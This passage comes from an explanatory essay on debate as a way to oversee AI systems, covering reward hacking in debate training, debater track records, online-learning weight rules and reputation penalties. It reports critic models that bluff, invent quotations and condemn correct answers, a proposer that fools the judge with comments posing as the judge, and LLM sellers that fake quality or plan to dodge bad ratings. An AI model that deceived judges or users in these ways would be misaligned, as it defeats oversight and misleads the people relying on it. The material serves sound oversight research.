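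In the longer version, the critic learned to condemn every proposal, even correct ones, in harsh and emotional language. It often began by agreeing that the proposal looked correct, then condemned it in the final statement, when the proposer could no longer answer. After the first 50 training steps, the weak judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct proposals. The stronger judge's accuracy declined in the same way, but more slowly and by less.

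Proposals were able to keep improving while the judge got worse because the training method compared each proposer's reward with the average over eight attempts at the same problem, so only differences between attempts mattered. Suppose half the attempts are correct, and the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of incorrect ones. A correct solution then earns 35 percentage points more than the average attempt. If the judge later accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones, a correct solution still earns 7.5 points more than average. Training still favours correct solutions, but the signal is only about a fifth as strong, and it would disappear if the judge rejected everything.

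Wells and colleagues treat the improvement as early evidence that debate has promise and don't claim to have shown that it beats other methods. Their results come from a single random seed. They had also worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts, and had not yet tested whether the critic needed training at all. According to the Google DeepMind study, the model had largely mastered this kind of problem before training, which may be why Wells and colleagues limited how long it could reason.

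### A critic with a word limit

Google DeepMind's August 2026 study used harder problems and more capable models. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class served as the debaters, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems unaided. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that trained on them.

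With no critic, the proposer learned to fool the judge, partly by inserting comments that pretended to come from the judge or the critic. Its validation accuracy, measured on problems outside the training set, peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap:

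*(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45*

The gain in peak accuracy is only about two percentage points, and the comparison rests on three runs without a critic, four with one and a single run on the correct answers. The steadier accuracy matters more in practice, because on questions whose answers nobody knows, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and they should stop training.

These results depended on limiting the length of the critic's statements. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote much longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their team write in a post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that accuracy collapsed in these runs. They therefore limited the critic's visible statement to 50, 100 or 150 words, but let it reason privately at any length.

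The limits kept the critic from dominating but did not make it honest. It found real gaps in the proposer's reasoning, but it also wrote in capital letters, quibbled over the wording of problems and insisted that solutions contained an "irrefutable flaw". When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting it to fewer than 50 visible words, the critic invented quotations and accused the proposer of misreading the question. Letting the proposer reply made this weaker judge more reliable, although the reply was often just as aggressive.

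Telling the critic to be honest didn't help. One version of its instructions called it an "Honest Broker" with a duty to confirm correct solutions, while another told it to make the strongest possible case against the proposer. After training, the critic behaved the same way under both, because its reward always rose when the judge rejected the solution.

### What an automatic objection is worth

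Wells and colleagues attribute the critic's behaviour mainly to its having no incentive to be honest and getting the last word. The DeepMind researchers point to the judge's preference for long answers and to the critic's advantage in seeing the solution before choosing its attack. Neither team blames a missing track record, and the causes they give seem real. But the last word can't be the whole explanation, since the critic also had it in DeepMind's main experiment, where the word limit was enough to keep training stable.

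That a record would have helped is an inference from Bayes' rule. Suppose three proposals in four are correct, and a selective critic objects to 90% of the incorrect ones and 10% of the correct ones. Its objection has a likelihood ratio of

*P(objection if incorrect) / P(objection if correct) = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9*

The odds that a proposal is wrong start at 1 to 3, and an objection raises them to 9 to 3. The judge should then think there is a 75% chance that it is wrong.

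A critic that always objects does so whether the proposal is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance that the proposal is wrong stays at 25%. A judge who knew the critic's record would ignore the bare fact that it had objected. If the critic objected to every wrong proposal but only 19 in 20 correct ones, an objection would raise the chance only to about 26%.

Suppose the judge doesn't know that the critic has changed, and still gives its objections as much weight as a selective critic's. The judge will reject every proposal and be wrong 75% of the time. If it ignores the objections and accepts every proposal, it will be wrong 25% of the time. Following the selective critic's advice would have made it wrong only 10% of the time. Knowing the record would therefore prevent most of the harm, but it wouldn't replace the information an honest critic would have provided.

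The judge could discover that the critic always objected just by counting its objections, without knowing which proposals were correct. If a critic has objected in all of its last 500 debates, its objections can't be separating good proposals from bad ones, unless every proposal was bad. If it had objected in only 60% of them, someone would have to establish whether the objections were right.

A judge that gives no weight to the fact that a critic objected can still consider what the objection says. In one of DeepMind's debates, the proposer gave a minimum value that no permitted numbers could produce, and the critic explained why in a few sentences. The judge could check that explanation whatever it thought of the critic. A critic's track record matters most when the critic says only that there must be a mistake somewhere, which may be all an honest debater can say about an obfuscated argument.

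These judges might not have used a record properly. DeepMind warned its judge that the critic was "instructed to find flaws, even if the solution is correct", but gave no figures for how often the critic's objections had been right. Zhang, Jiang and Lu found that language models can identify the source with the better record and still not follow it. Neither 2026 experiment compared judges with and without access to the critic's record.

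### Whether a lying critic matters

The DeepMind team thinks it is acceptable for a critic to lie as long as the proposer improves, since developers will use only the proposer's opening answer after training. The team's post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. The proposer then has to produce solutions that withstand the harshest criticism, even when it is dishonest.

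Some of the results support this. The researchers told a critic to mislead the weakened judge by attacking correct solutions and defending incorrect ones. The critic invented arithmetic mistakes, and the judge often believed it. The judge's verdicts were worse than with an ordinary critic, but the proposer still became about as accurate. The proposer also improved in Wells and colleagues' experiment, while the critic became less honest.

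But this works only while correct solutions win more often than incorrect ones. Without word limits, the critic won almost every time and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The team acknowledges that the limits may also prevent the critic from explaining subtle mistakes. A judge who could discount empty objections might be able to let the critic write more, though the team didn't test this in these experiments.

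The comparison with a lawyer also assumes that the judge understands the lawyer's role. Jurors know that a defence lawyer will call the client innocent in every case, so they give that claim almost no weight and listen to the evidence. A frozen judge that takes each new claim of an irrefutable flaw at face value does not discount it in this way.

Using one set of weights for both roles raises a further worry. The DeepMind team hopes that debate will prevent bad habits that form when a judge mistakenly rewards misconduct, since such habits could spread to the model's other behaviour. Each time the critic wins by bluffing, though, the judge rewards misconduct in the same weights that will later answer users' questions. The team found no sign that bluffing as a critic made the proposer's mathematics worse, but a maths score doesn't measure whether the model has become more willing to deceive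 people elsewhere.

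## Giving the judge a debater's record

Telling a judge how reliable each debater has been can help it discount a critic's bluffs. Whoever builds the record has to decide what goes into it, and a language model judge may ignore the record or rely on it too much.

### What the record should count

When researchers assign the sides in a debate, a judge learns nothing about a debater from how often its answers were right. So the record has to count something the debater chose to say, such as a proposer's own answers, a critic's objections, or the quotations and calculations in an argument.

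In self-play, each role needs a separate record. Separately trained models could each have their own record, and the judge would learn more from these if some models were more honest than others. But one model might also argue much better than its opponent, and debate works best when the sides are evenly matched.

While a model is still training, its recent claims are a better guide to its current accuracy than its full record, but there are fewer of them. Suppose the share of a critic's objections that are right falls steadily from 90% to 40% over 500 debates. The average is 65% over all 500 debates and 45% over the last 100, which is much closer to the current 40%. But if someone checks only one debate in ten, the last 100 debates add just ten entries to the record, and an estimate from ten entries is typically off by about 16 percentage points.

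Dividing the record by topic has a similar drawback. With 400 checked claims, an estimate of 80% is typically off by two percentage points. If those claims are spread evenly over 20 topics, the estimate for each topic is typically off by nine. Separating claims by what the debater stood to gain may be more useful, since liars mostly lie when they have something to gain.

Someone other than the judge has to establish which claims were true. If the record consists of the judge's own verdicts, a debater improves its record by fooling the judge, and the judge trusts it more next time. For problems with known answers, a program can do the checking. For other questions, developers have to wait for events or pay for slow expert review, and the record will cover only the claims they managed to check. Even an unbiased checker's mistakes make debaters look more alike than they are. If the checker is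 wrong one time in ten, debaters that are right 95% and 60% of the time will appear to be right 86% and 58% of the time.

### Updating weights after every outcome

Online learning is the study of how to make a series of decisions with feedback after each one. It has a standard rule for deciding whom to follow as a record grows, called multiplicative weights. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, describe the version used here, which is known as Hedge:

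1. The judge gives each of N arguers a weight of 1.
2. All the arguers answer a question, and the judge follows one of them, chosen at random with probability proportional to weight.
3. Someone establishes the right answer, and each arguer receives a loss between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no answer, the loss is 0 if the arguer was right and 1 if the arguer was wrong.
4. The judge updates every weight and moves on to the next question.

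The update is

*new weight = old weight × exp(−η · loss)*

where η, the learning rate, sets how severely the judge treats a mistake. If η is 0.136, each wrong answer costs an arguer about 13% of its weight. Alice, the engineer who was wrong about 4 claims in 40, would have a weight of 0.58, and Bob, who was wrong about 16, would have a weight of 0.11. The judge would follow Alice with odds of about five to one, which is close to what Bayes' rule gave for the bridge.

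The agreement is a coincidence. If both engineers continued at the same rates for 400 claims, Bayes' rule would still put the odds that Alice is right in a disagreement at about six to one, but the ratio of their weights would be about 12 million to one. A judge can use the weights to decide whom to follow over many questions, but would become far too confident if it treated them as the odds that a particular claim is true.

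The rule comes with a guarantee about regret, which here means the judge's expected total loss minus the total loss of the best single arguer. Over T questions,

*regret ≤ √((T/2) · ln N)*

With 10 arguers and 1,000 questions, the bound on the judge's extra errors is √(500 × 2.303), or about 34. If the best arguer is wrong 100 times, the judge should expect to be wrong at most 134 times, even without knowing at the start which arguer was best. Increasing the number of arguers to 1,000 raises the bound on extra errors only to 59. The guarantee is much weaker over a short series. With 10 arguers and 40 questions, the bound is 6.8 extra errors, or 17% of the questions.

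The proof compares the best arguer's weight with the total weight. Write L for the judge's expected total loss and L\* for the best arguer's total loss. At the end, the best arguer's weight is exp(−ηL\*), and the total can't be less than that. The total starts at N. In each round the update multiplies it by at most exp(−η · the judge's expected loss + η²/8), by a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma. Therefore

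*exp(−ηL\*) ≤ N · exp(−ηL + η²T/8)*

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

*L − L\* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8*

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), which is where the 0.136 comes from. Each of the two terms is then about 17.

The guarantee is only as good as the best arguer, so if all ten arguers mistakenly accept the same obfuscated argument, the judge can be wrong too.

### Arguers who protect their weight

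Arguers who care how much weight they are given may not report what they believe. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, consider experts who each report a probability and want as much weight as possible. The paper gives the example of pollsters, whom FiveThirtyEight rated publicly. It also notes that some weather forecasters report a 5% chance of rain as 25%, because people dislike being surprised by rain.

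Suppose the loss is the distance between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. An arguer who thinks a claim is 49% likely has an expected loss of 0.4998 if she says so:

*0.49 × 0.51 + 0.51 × 0.49 = 0.4998*

If she reports 0% instead, her expected loss is 0.49, so she does slightly better by claiming to be certain. If a second arguer is sincerely certain that the claim is true, the two arguers' average belief is 74.5%, but the judge sees one report of 0% and one of 100% and has to break a tie.

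Squaring the distance removes this incentive. If an arguer believes b and reports p, her expected loss is

*(p − b)² + b(1 − b)*

which is smallest when p = b. Statisticians call a loss proper when honest reports minimise its expected value. Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that the squared loss keeps experts honest under an older rule that multiplies each weight by 1 − η · loss. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) explains why: if the weight falls in a straight line as the loss rises, an arguer who maximises her expected weight also minimises her expected loss. The exponential rule curves slightly. With η at 0.136, an arguer who is 80% sure would do best to report about 81%.

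The judge may not be free to choose any loss, because the same loss also measures the judge's own mistakes. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that if the loss is the simple distance between forecast and outcome and the experts are selfish, then under mild technical conditions no algorithm can make the average regret per question shrink to zero. Their best randomised method that keeps experts honest could still lose up to 2.62 times as much as the best expert.

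Even the squared loss can fail when arguers care about their share of the total weight, as people who compete for influence usually do. Freeman and colleagues give an example in which one expert thinks an event is 50% likely and all the others say it won't happen. If it happens, the others lose a lot of weight, so each unit of her weight is a larger share of the total. Doing well in that case therefore matters more to her, and she reports more than 50%. With ten experts and η = 1/2, her best report is about 62%.

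Their remedy compares each expert's loss with the average loss, weighted by the experts' current shares:

*new share = old share × (1 − η · (own loss − average loss))*

An expert's next share is now a linear function of her own loss, so with any proper loss her best strategy is to be honest. The worst-case regret bound is 2√(T ln N), or about 96 in the example with ten arguers and 1,000 questions, up from 34. On data from a FiveThirtyEight prediction contest, though, the regret was almost identical to that of standard methods that don't guarantee honesty.

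Freeman and colleagues' proof covers experts who look only one question ahead. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) uses lotteries to extend the guarantee to experts who care about any later question. For each past question, the judge draws one expert at random and gives that expert a penalty point with probability 1/2 + loss/4. The judge then follows the expert with the fewest points, and repeats all the draws before the next question. A lower expected loss always means a lower chance of a penalty, so experts do best by reporting honestly, whichever later question they care about. Regret grows in proportion to √(TN), apart from a logarithmic factor. The proof assumes that each expert's beliefs about different questions are independent, which seems doubtful for a series of debates on one subject.

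These results all concern experts who want only influence. A debater whose reward depends on the verdict also wants to win the current debate, and it would probably lose if it honestly reported that its own claim was only 40% likely. Honest scoring removes the incentive to misreport that scoring itself creates, but not the incentive to misreport in order to win the debate.

### A credibility score for a team of models

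*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) describes a system that learns how far to trust each of several language models. In the main experiments, five copies of a small model answered each question. The researchers told three of them to introduce subtle mistakes without saying so. The copies exchanged messages and could revise their answers. Another copy, the coordinator, then combined the results into a final answer.

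Every agent starts with the same credibility score, for example 0.5. After each question, a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, gives the team's answer a reward between −1 and 1 and estimates how much each agent contributed to it. The update resembles the older multiplicative rule:

*new score = old score × (1 + η · contribution · reward)*

The coordinator receives the scores when it combines the next set of answers. The agents never receive the evaluator's estimates of their contributions, so that they can't game the evaluation.

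Giving the coordinator the scores raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 23% to 42% for a team of Llama models and from 65% to 75.5% for a team of Qwen models. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, accuracy stayed near 31% with one to four adversaries among the five agents, while the simpler strategies never exceeded 24%.

The results were less impressive elsewhere. A simple majority vote beat the credibility scores on GSM8K. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to mistakes in judging who contributed what to the mathematical reasoning. They write that the scores raised accuracy for every model, but their results include a seven-point loss for one team on open-ended research questions.

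The system also depends heavily on the evaluator that supplies the feedback. When a small Llama model replaced GPT-4o mini as the evaluator, the Qwen team's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54%. GPT-4o mini also often rewarded incorrect code. On 50 programming problems, a Llama model answering alone was right 32% of the time, while the team with credibility scores was right at most 16% of the time. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that if a good enough evaluator is available, having it do the task directly may be better.

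The scores depend on the team's answer rather than on whether each agent was right, so they are not quite track records. In one worked example, an agent's score rose even though its answer was wrong, because the evaluator rated it as having contributed less than the others to the team's mistake.

These agents also cooperated on an answer and were not rewarded for persuading a judge. The adversaries followed a fixed instruction and often became easier to influence as the discussion went on, but a debater in training would adapt to whatever the scores missed. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a learned score can limit the damage from crude saboteurs when the feedback is accurate, but weak evidence about debate.

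### Whether language models use a record

A coordinator or judge that receives a score still has to act on it. In the experiment on this by Zhang and colleagues, two sources gave conflicting reports. One had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers then swapped the two records, kept everything else the same, and measured how often the model's choice changed with them:

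| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

By the formula used for the two engineers, the better source has an 80% chance of being right when the two sources disagree. A judge who must pick a side with no other evidence should always pick that source, which would give a change of 100 points. A judge who picked each source as often as it was likely to be right would show a change of 60. Most of these models fell short of 100, though GPT-5.4 responded strongly to whether several reports rested on independent evidence.

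Changing the instructions helped some models. For Qwen3.5-27B, repeating the relevant facts at the end raised the effect of the swap from 1 point to 26, and organising the facts into a ledger with a rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, hardly responded to the records under any version of the instructions.

Some models follow advice even when they learn that it is worthless. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, multiple-choice questions with four options, together with a suggested answer. They stated how often the adviser was right, from 0% to 100% of the time. If an adviser is right with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on the suggested answer by

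*3r / (1 − r)*

At a stated accuracy of 25%, which is chance, the advice should make no difference. Below 25%, it should count against the suggested answer, and at 0% it should rule that answer out. But both models became more likely to choose the suggested answer even when the stated accuracy was 0%.

The models responded to the stated accuracy, but far too little. Raising it from 5% to 95% should have multiplied the odds on the suggested answer by about 360. The average shift corresponds to a factor of 4.3 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma. Both models also moved slightly towards suggestions from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", but moved strongly away from an option when a professor said it was *not* the answer. So they could use explicit advice against an option, but didn't treat a suggestion from a source with a terrible record as evidence against the suggested answer.

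Guo and colleagues chose small models because they needed hundreds of answers to each question, so their figures may not apply to larger models. Their hints also came without any argument. A judge in a debate would see arguments too, which would give it more information but could distract it from the debater's record.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found a related problem in larger models. Six models read a workplace conversation in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, then made their own estimates. In some versions, one source supported its figure with statistics that could not have been right. For example, it reported a customer retention rate of 49% from a sample of 2,400, with a confidence interval 0.06 points wide, when the interval should have been about four points wide.

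When the models reviewed such a claim alone, all six identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time, but in the conversation they mostly gave the source credit for it. Averaged over three subjects, impossible statistics increased a source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did. This average includes a marketing example whose flaw the models seldom noticed even in isolation, so some of the effect came from failing to detect flaws. But the models' written reasoning shows that they sometimes endorsed a source despite noticing a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the impossible interval in 29% of cases and still endorsed the source in about half of those.

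Pradhan and Goley tested the quality of a source's evidence, not its record. Their result still suggests that a judge model may not use a debater's record when it also has to follow an argument, even if it passes a test on the record alone.

### Computing the discount outside the judge

A program could apply the record instead. The judge would read the debate without knowing who was arguing and report a likelihood ratio for how strongly the arguments favoured one side over the other. The program would then multiply this ratio by the odds from the record.

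Suppose the record favours Alice by five to one and the judge finds that the arguments favour her by two to one. The program multiplies these to get odds of ten to one, or 91%. The judge must not see the record, because a judge who allowed for it would already report ten to one. The program would then count the record twice and reach odds of 50 to one, or 98%.

The judge could also make the opposite mistake and rely too much on a record, which is another reason to withhold it. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four models to check whether answers cited technical standards that newer ones had replaced. The record covered documents rather than arguers, but the models, like a judge given a debater's record, had to combine it with what they could read for themselves. With a correct record, the models caught at least 47 of 48 outdated citations, as a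 simple lookup would have.

The researchers then removed half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated documents as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 citations to them from the texts alone, and one with the incomplete record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and Gemma 4 26B from 13 to none.

A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every model except Gemma. It also brought back false alarms about documents that the record correctly listed as in force. Shah and colleagues think this looks more like a return to judging from the texts alone than better use of the record. Wording may therefore switch a judge between relying on a record and ignoring it, without getting it to weigh the record against the texts.

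A program applies the same discount every time, and developers can inspect and correct the formula. But the program needs a sensible likelihood ratio from the judge, which language models may not supply. Developers could compare the judge's reported ratios with the outcomes of checked debates and adjust the ratios to match. A debater's record should count only towards the parts of an argument that the judge couldn't check, and it is harder to make a single ratio for the whole debate reflect that.

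There is little direct evidence on how well this would work. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested a version in which a formula, rather than a language model, used the credibility scores to choose among the agents' answers. It raised accuracy on three mathematics sets by 2 to 6 percentage points, less than most of the gains with a coordinator. But the two sets of gains aren't comparable, because the agents in that version didn't talk to one another, which gave the adversaries less opportunity to do harm.

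The stronger reason to use a program is that some judges barely respond to a record and others let it override what they can read. Developers who prefer to give the record to the judge could first run a swap test like the one Zhang and colleagues ran. A model such as GPT-6 Sol might pass, but its 100-point response came when the other evidence was balanced. The judge also has to let strong evidence outweigh the record.

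### When a debater with a poor record is right

A judge who gives any less weight to a debater's claims because of a poor record will sometimes dismiss a true one. The risk is greatest when the judge can't check the claim, because strong evidence then can't outweigh the record.

If only one in twenty of a critic's past objections was right, and the critic can now say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, the chance that the new objection is right stays at about 5%.

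A judge who ignores 100 such objections will miss about five real mistakes. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed mistake does. If missing one is 50 times as bad as having to investigate an objection, ignoring all 100 is 2.5 times as bad as investigating them all, so the judge should investigate even though the critic is nearly always wrong. It therefore seems better to use a low probability to decide how much to check a claim than to reject the claim outright.

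Multiplicative weights can be harsher than Bayes' rule here, because they don't take the argument into account. With η at 0.136, an arguer with 30 more wrong answers than a rival has less than a fiftieth of the rival's weight, and must then make 30 fewer mistakes than the rival to draw level. This is particularly unfair to a new checkpoint that inherits an earlier checkpoint's record, since training has changed the model since then.

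A judge who stops listening to a debater may also never discover that it has improved. Freeman and colleagues consider a judge who can hear only one expert on each question. In their method, the judge sometimes chooses the expert uniformly at random, so even an expert with very little weight is occasionally heard. This makes the judge somewhat less accurate, since the regret bound then grows with T^(2/3) instead of √T.

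Telling a judge to be more sceptical has a similar drawback, since the judge may also discount valid evidence. Pradhan and Goley gave their models a checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for. They measured influence on a scale from 0, where the model followed the other sources, to 1, where it followed the source that gave the statistics. With the checklist, the influence of impossible statistics on Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.64 to 0.19, but the influence of valid statistics also fell, from 0.72 to 0.42. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, but that description doesn't seem to fit every model. For GPT-5.4, the checklist reduced the influence of impossible statistics by 0.22 and that of valid ones by only 0.04. However, the checklist named the errors in advance, and a judge facing an obfuscated argument would have no such list.

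## Making a debater's reward depend on its record

A judge who distrusts a debater because of its record of lying will rule against it more often, which lowers its reward in later debates. Ordinary training never links that loss to the earlier lies, so the loss doesn't deter lying. Developers could create the link by rewarding debaters for a whole series of debates, by keeping only the debaters with the best records, or by letting one exposed lie count against everything else a debater says in the same debate. Nobody seems to have tested these three proposals on trained debaters, although people have tried something similar to the third.

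### Linking debates into a series

In a linked series, a trust score carries over from one debate to the next:

1. The debater starts with a trust score of 0.5.
2. The judge reads each debate together with the debater's current score.
3. After each debate, someone checks a sample of the debater's claims and raises or lowers the score.
4. The series ends with a probability of 5% after each debate, so it lasts 20 debates on average.
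5. Training adds up the debater's rewards over the series and makes the statements from the best series more likely.

The random ending keeps the debater from knowing which debate is its last. If every series had exactly 20 debates, a lie in the twentieth could not reduce the debater's reward in later ones, because there would be none. The debater could then lose its reason to be honest in the nineteenth, and so on back to the first, as in the chain-store game.

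In self-play, both debaters are copies of the same model, so one copy's earlier lie is weak evidence of which side is lying now. The score works mostly as a punishment, and a judge who follows it will sometimes reject a correct answer only because the copy defending it has the lower score. Training the debaters separately would reduce this problem.

Adding up rewards across debates also makes it harder to tell during training which statements helped. If a win is worth 1 point and each side wins half the time, the total over 20 debates typically varies by about 2.2 points, compared with 0.5 for a single debate. Detecting that a particular lie lowers the total by half a point would therefore take about 20 times as many examples.

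### Keeping the debaters with the best records

Developers could instead train several debaters and choose between them:

1. Train ten debaters with different weights on single debates.
2. Match them at random and check a sample of each debater's claims.
3. At regular intervals, delete the two debaters with the worst records and replace them with copies of the two with the best.
4. Resume training.

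This procedure adapts population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*). The version for debate would rank debaters by how many of their claims were true instead of by how much reward they earned.

The ranking would require checking many claims. Suppose that 90% of one debater's claims are true and 80% of another's. If someone checks 50 claims from each, the first debater ranks higher about 92% of the time. With only ten claims from each, this falls to about three-quarters. Repeated copying also makes the debaters more alike, so their records gradually become less useful for telling them apart.

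### When one false claim discredits the rest

A record can also begin and end within a single debate:

1. Each debater makes several claims in support of its answer.
2. The opponent picks one claim, and the judge settles whether it is true.
3. If it is false, the judge lowers the credence of the debater's other claims by an amount that the rules specify.
4. The verdict, and so the reward, depends on these lower credences.

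Suppose the judge thinks a debater is equally likely to be careful, with 5% of its claims false, or careless, with 50% false. If a randomly chosen claim turns out to be false, the judge should raise the probability that the debater is careless from 50% to 91%, and lower the probability that any other claim is true from about 73% to 54%. So if a debater adds one lie to nine true claims and the lie is found, the judge has reason to trust the other nine less.

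The rule would be hard on honest debaters who make long arguments. If an honest debater makes 100 claims, each with a 1% chance of being false, there is a 63% chance that at least one is false, and the opponent will look for it. The rule should lower credence less when an opponent finds one false claim by searching all 100 than when a random check finds it. The human judges in Michael and colleagues' debates did something similar without a formula when they ruled heavily against debaters they had caught in an obvious lie.

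Barnes and Christiano's cross-examination rule, which lets a debater question a saved copy of its opponent, is a related check within a single debate. A debater that has called an old bridge "safe" would prefer to have meant safe for cars if the debate later turns to lorries, or safe in dry weather if it turns to floods.

The saved copy has no record of which part of the argument the debate has followed since, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. The opponent can quote the copy's answers to the judge. A dishonest debater must then either settle every detail in advance, which gives the opponent fixed claims to attack, or risk contradicting itself.

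In the experiments with people, the teammate who stood in for the copy could read the debate only up to the original statement, which gave debaters a reason to write clear notes about what they meant. Barnes and Christiano also considered letting debaters change their earlier choices when an answer surprised them, but that required some good faith.

In theory, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which theorists believe is a larger class and which includes problems whose solutions are too long for anyone to read. Like the original result, this assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Cross-examination doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. A debater that doesn't know where the flaw in its argument is can consistently say that each step is very probably true. Its saved copy can say the same, so the opponent has no contradiction to quote.

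### Whether lost trust adds anything to a penalty

The threat of losing trust can deter a particular lie only if someone is likely to find evidence against the claim later. In training, the people who receive that evidence also control the reward, so they could subtract reward for the lie directly, without changing how much anyone trusts the debater.

The two punishments can be equally strong. Suppose an adviser has a discount factor of 0.95 and faces an even chance of being exposed ten periods after she lies. Exposure would cost her about 12 periods' income at today's value, so under the earlier deterrence condition she would not lie for a gain of less than about six periods' income. Developers could have the same effect on a debater by subtracting 12 debates' worth of reward for each exposed lie. If they can check only rarely, they can make the penalty larger.

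A direct penalty also has some advantages. It deters lies in the last debate as much as in the first. Training can apply it to the debate that contained the lie instead of spreading the blame over a series. The judge doesn't have to rule against a correct answer to punish an earlier lie, and a debater can't escape the penalty by starting a new series.

A penalty may come too late to matter. If someone shows after a year that a claim was false, training will have changed the weights many times, and penalizing the old transcript may have little effect on what the model does now. A trust score would have the same delay, though, and it might count against a checkpoint quite unlike the one that lied.

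The argument therefore seems right about deterrence where developers control the reward. But a record of earlier claims may still help a judge who has to decide today, when a penalty next year would come too late to help.

A record can also combine evidence that is too weak to prove any single lie. Suppose an honest debater draws complaints on 10% of its claims and a dishonest one on 20%. One complaint only doubles the odds that a debater is dishonest. But over 200 claims, a rule that flags any debater with more than 30 complaints would catch about 96% of dishonest debaters and wrongly flag about 1% of honest ones. Developers could then subtract reward from flagged debaters, which would require the record but would not require anyone to trust those debaters less.

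Reputation has a clearer role when the people who rely on an AI system don't control its reward. A company can stop buying from another company's AI agent, but it can't retrain the agent. Three experiments from 2026 tested how language models behave in roughly this situation.

### Sellers with ratings and sellers with deposits

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online market in which GPT-4o played ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds. Sellers could make high-quality goods for $4 each or low-quality goods for $2. The market set a price of $8 for anything a seller advertised as high quality and $3 for anything else. Buyers found out the true quality only after paying, and then gave the seller a thumbs up or down.

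A seller earned $4 on an honest high-quality item and $6 on a fake, meaning a low-quality item that it advertised as high quality. Buyers had enough money to buy everything on sale, and did so regardless of ratings. A bad rating therefore didn't reduce a seller's profit, and a seller who cared only about profit would have sold nothing but fakes. But fakes made up about 13% of sales, or 45.8 out of 357 in an average run.

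It is hard to tell whether reputation was responsible, because there was no version of the market without ratings for comparison. The sellers also often wrote about repairing trust after bad ratings, so they may have overestimated how much ratings mattered. When the researchers asked about their plans, all the sellers said they intended to exploit the approaching end of the game, and about 63% of answers showed an interest in returning under a new identity to shed a bad record.

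In another version, sellers could back their claims with warrants. For a high-quality claim, the seller deposited $8. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim, and received the deposit if it was false. If buyers challenge false claims with probability p, a fake with a warrant earns on average

*6 − 8p dollars*

which is less than the honest $4 when p is more than 1/4. With warrants available, fakes fell to about 3% of sales, or 14.0 out of 461.6, and both sellers and buyers were better off.

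A warrant is a direct penalty. The seller loses the deposit in the same round, so the threat is as strong in the last round as in the first. The improvement is therefore evidence for penalties more than for reputation. Warrants were voluntary, so a seller could still offer a fake without one. Lei and colleagues also ran markets in which the sellers exchanged messages and learned of a financial pressure. When the pressure was a price war, there were 8.0 fakes per run with warrants and 9.8 without. With five runs of each version, that difference is too small to mean much.

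### A penalty based on complaints

The buyers in that market could always recognise a fake once they had it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, designed a penalty for platforms that never learn whether a seller's claims are true and see only complaints. Some misled buyers don't complain, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake.

The researchers had four language models write product listings in competition with one another. Even with an instruction to be honest, the models' fabrication rates were 63–80%, where the fabrication rate is the share of the features they added that the product's record didn't support. The penalty lowers a seller's reputation, a number from 0 to 1, by

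*c × (1 + λ × reputation) × (complaint rate − τ)*

and is zero if the complaint rate is below τ. The constant c sets its overall strength. With τ at 0.075, slightly above the rate of mistaken complaints, honest sellers pay nothing. The researchers set λ at about 3.6, which makes the penalty 4.6 times as severe for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with the worst, because they assumed that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty, compared with 91% under a flat penalty for every complaint.

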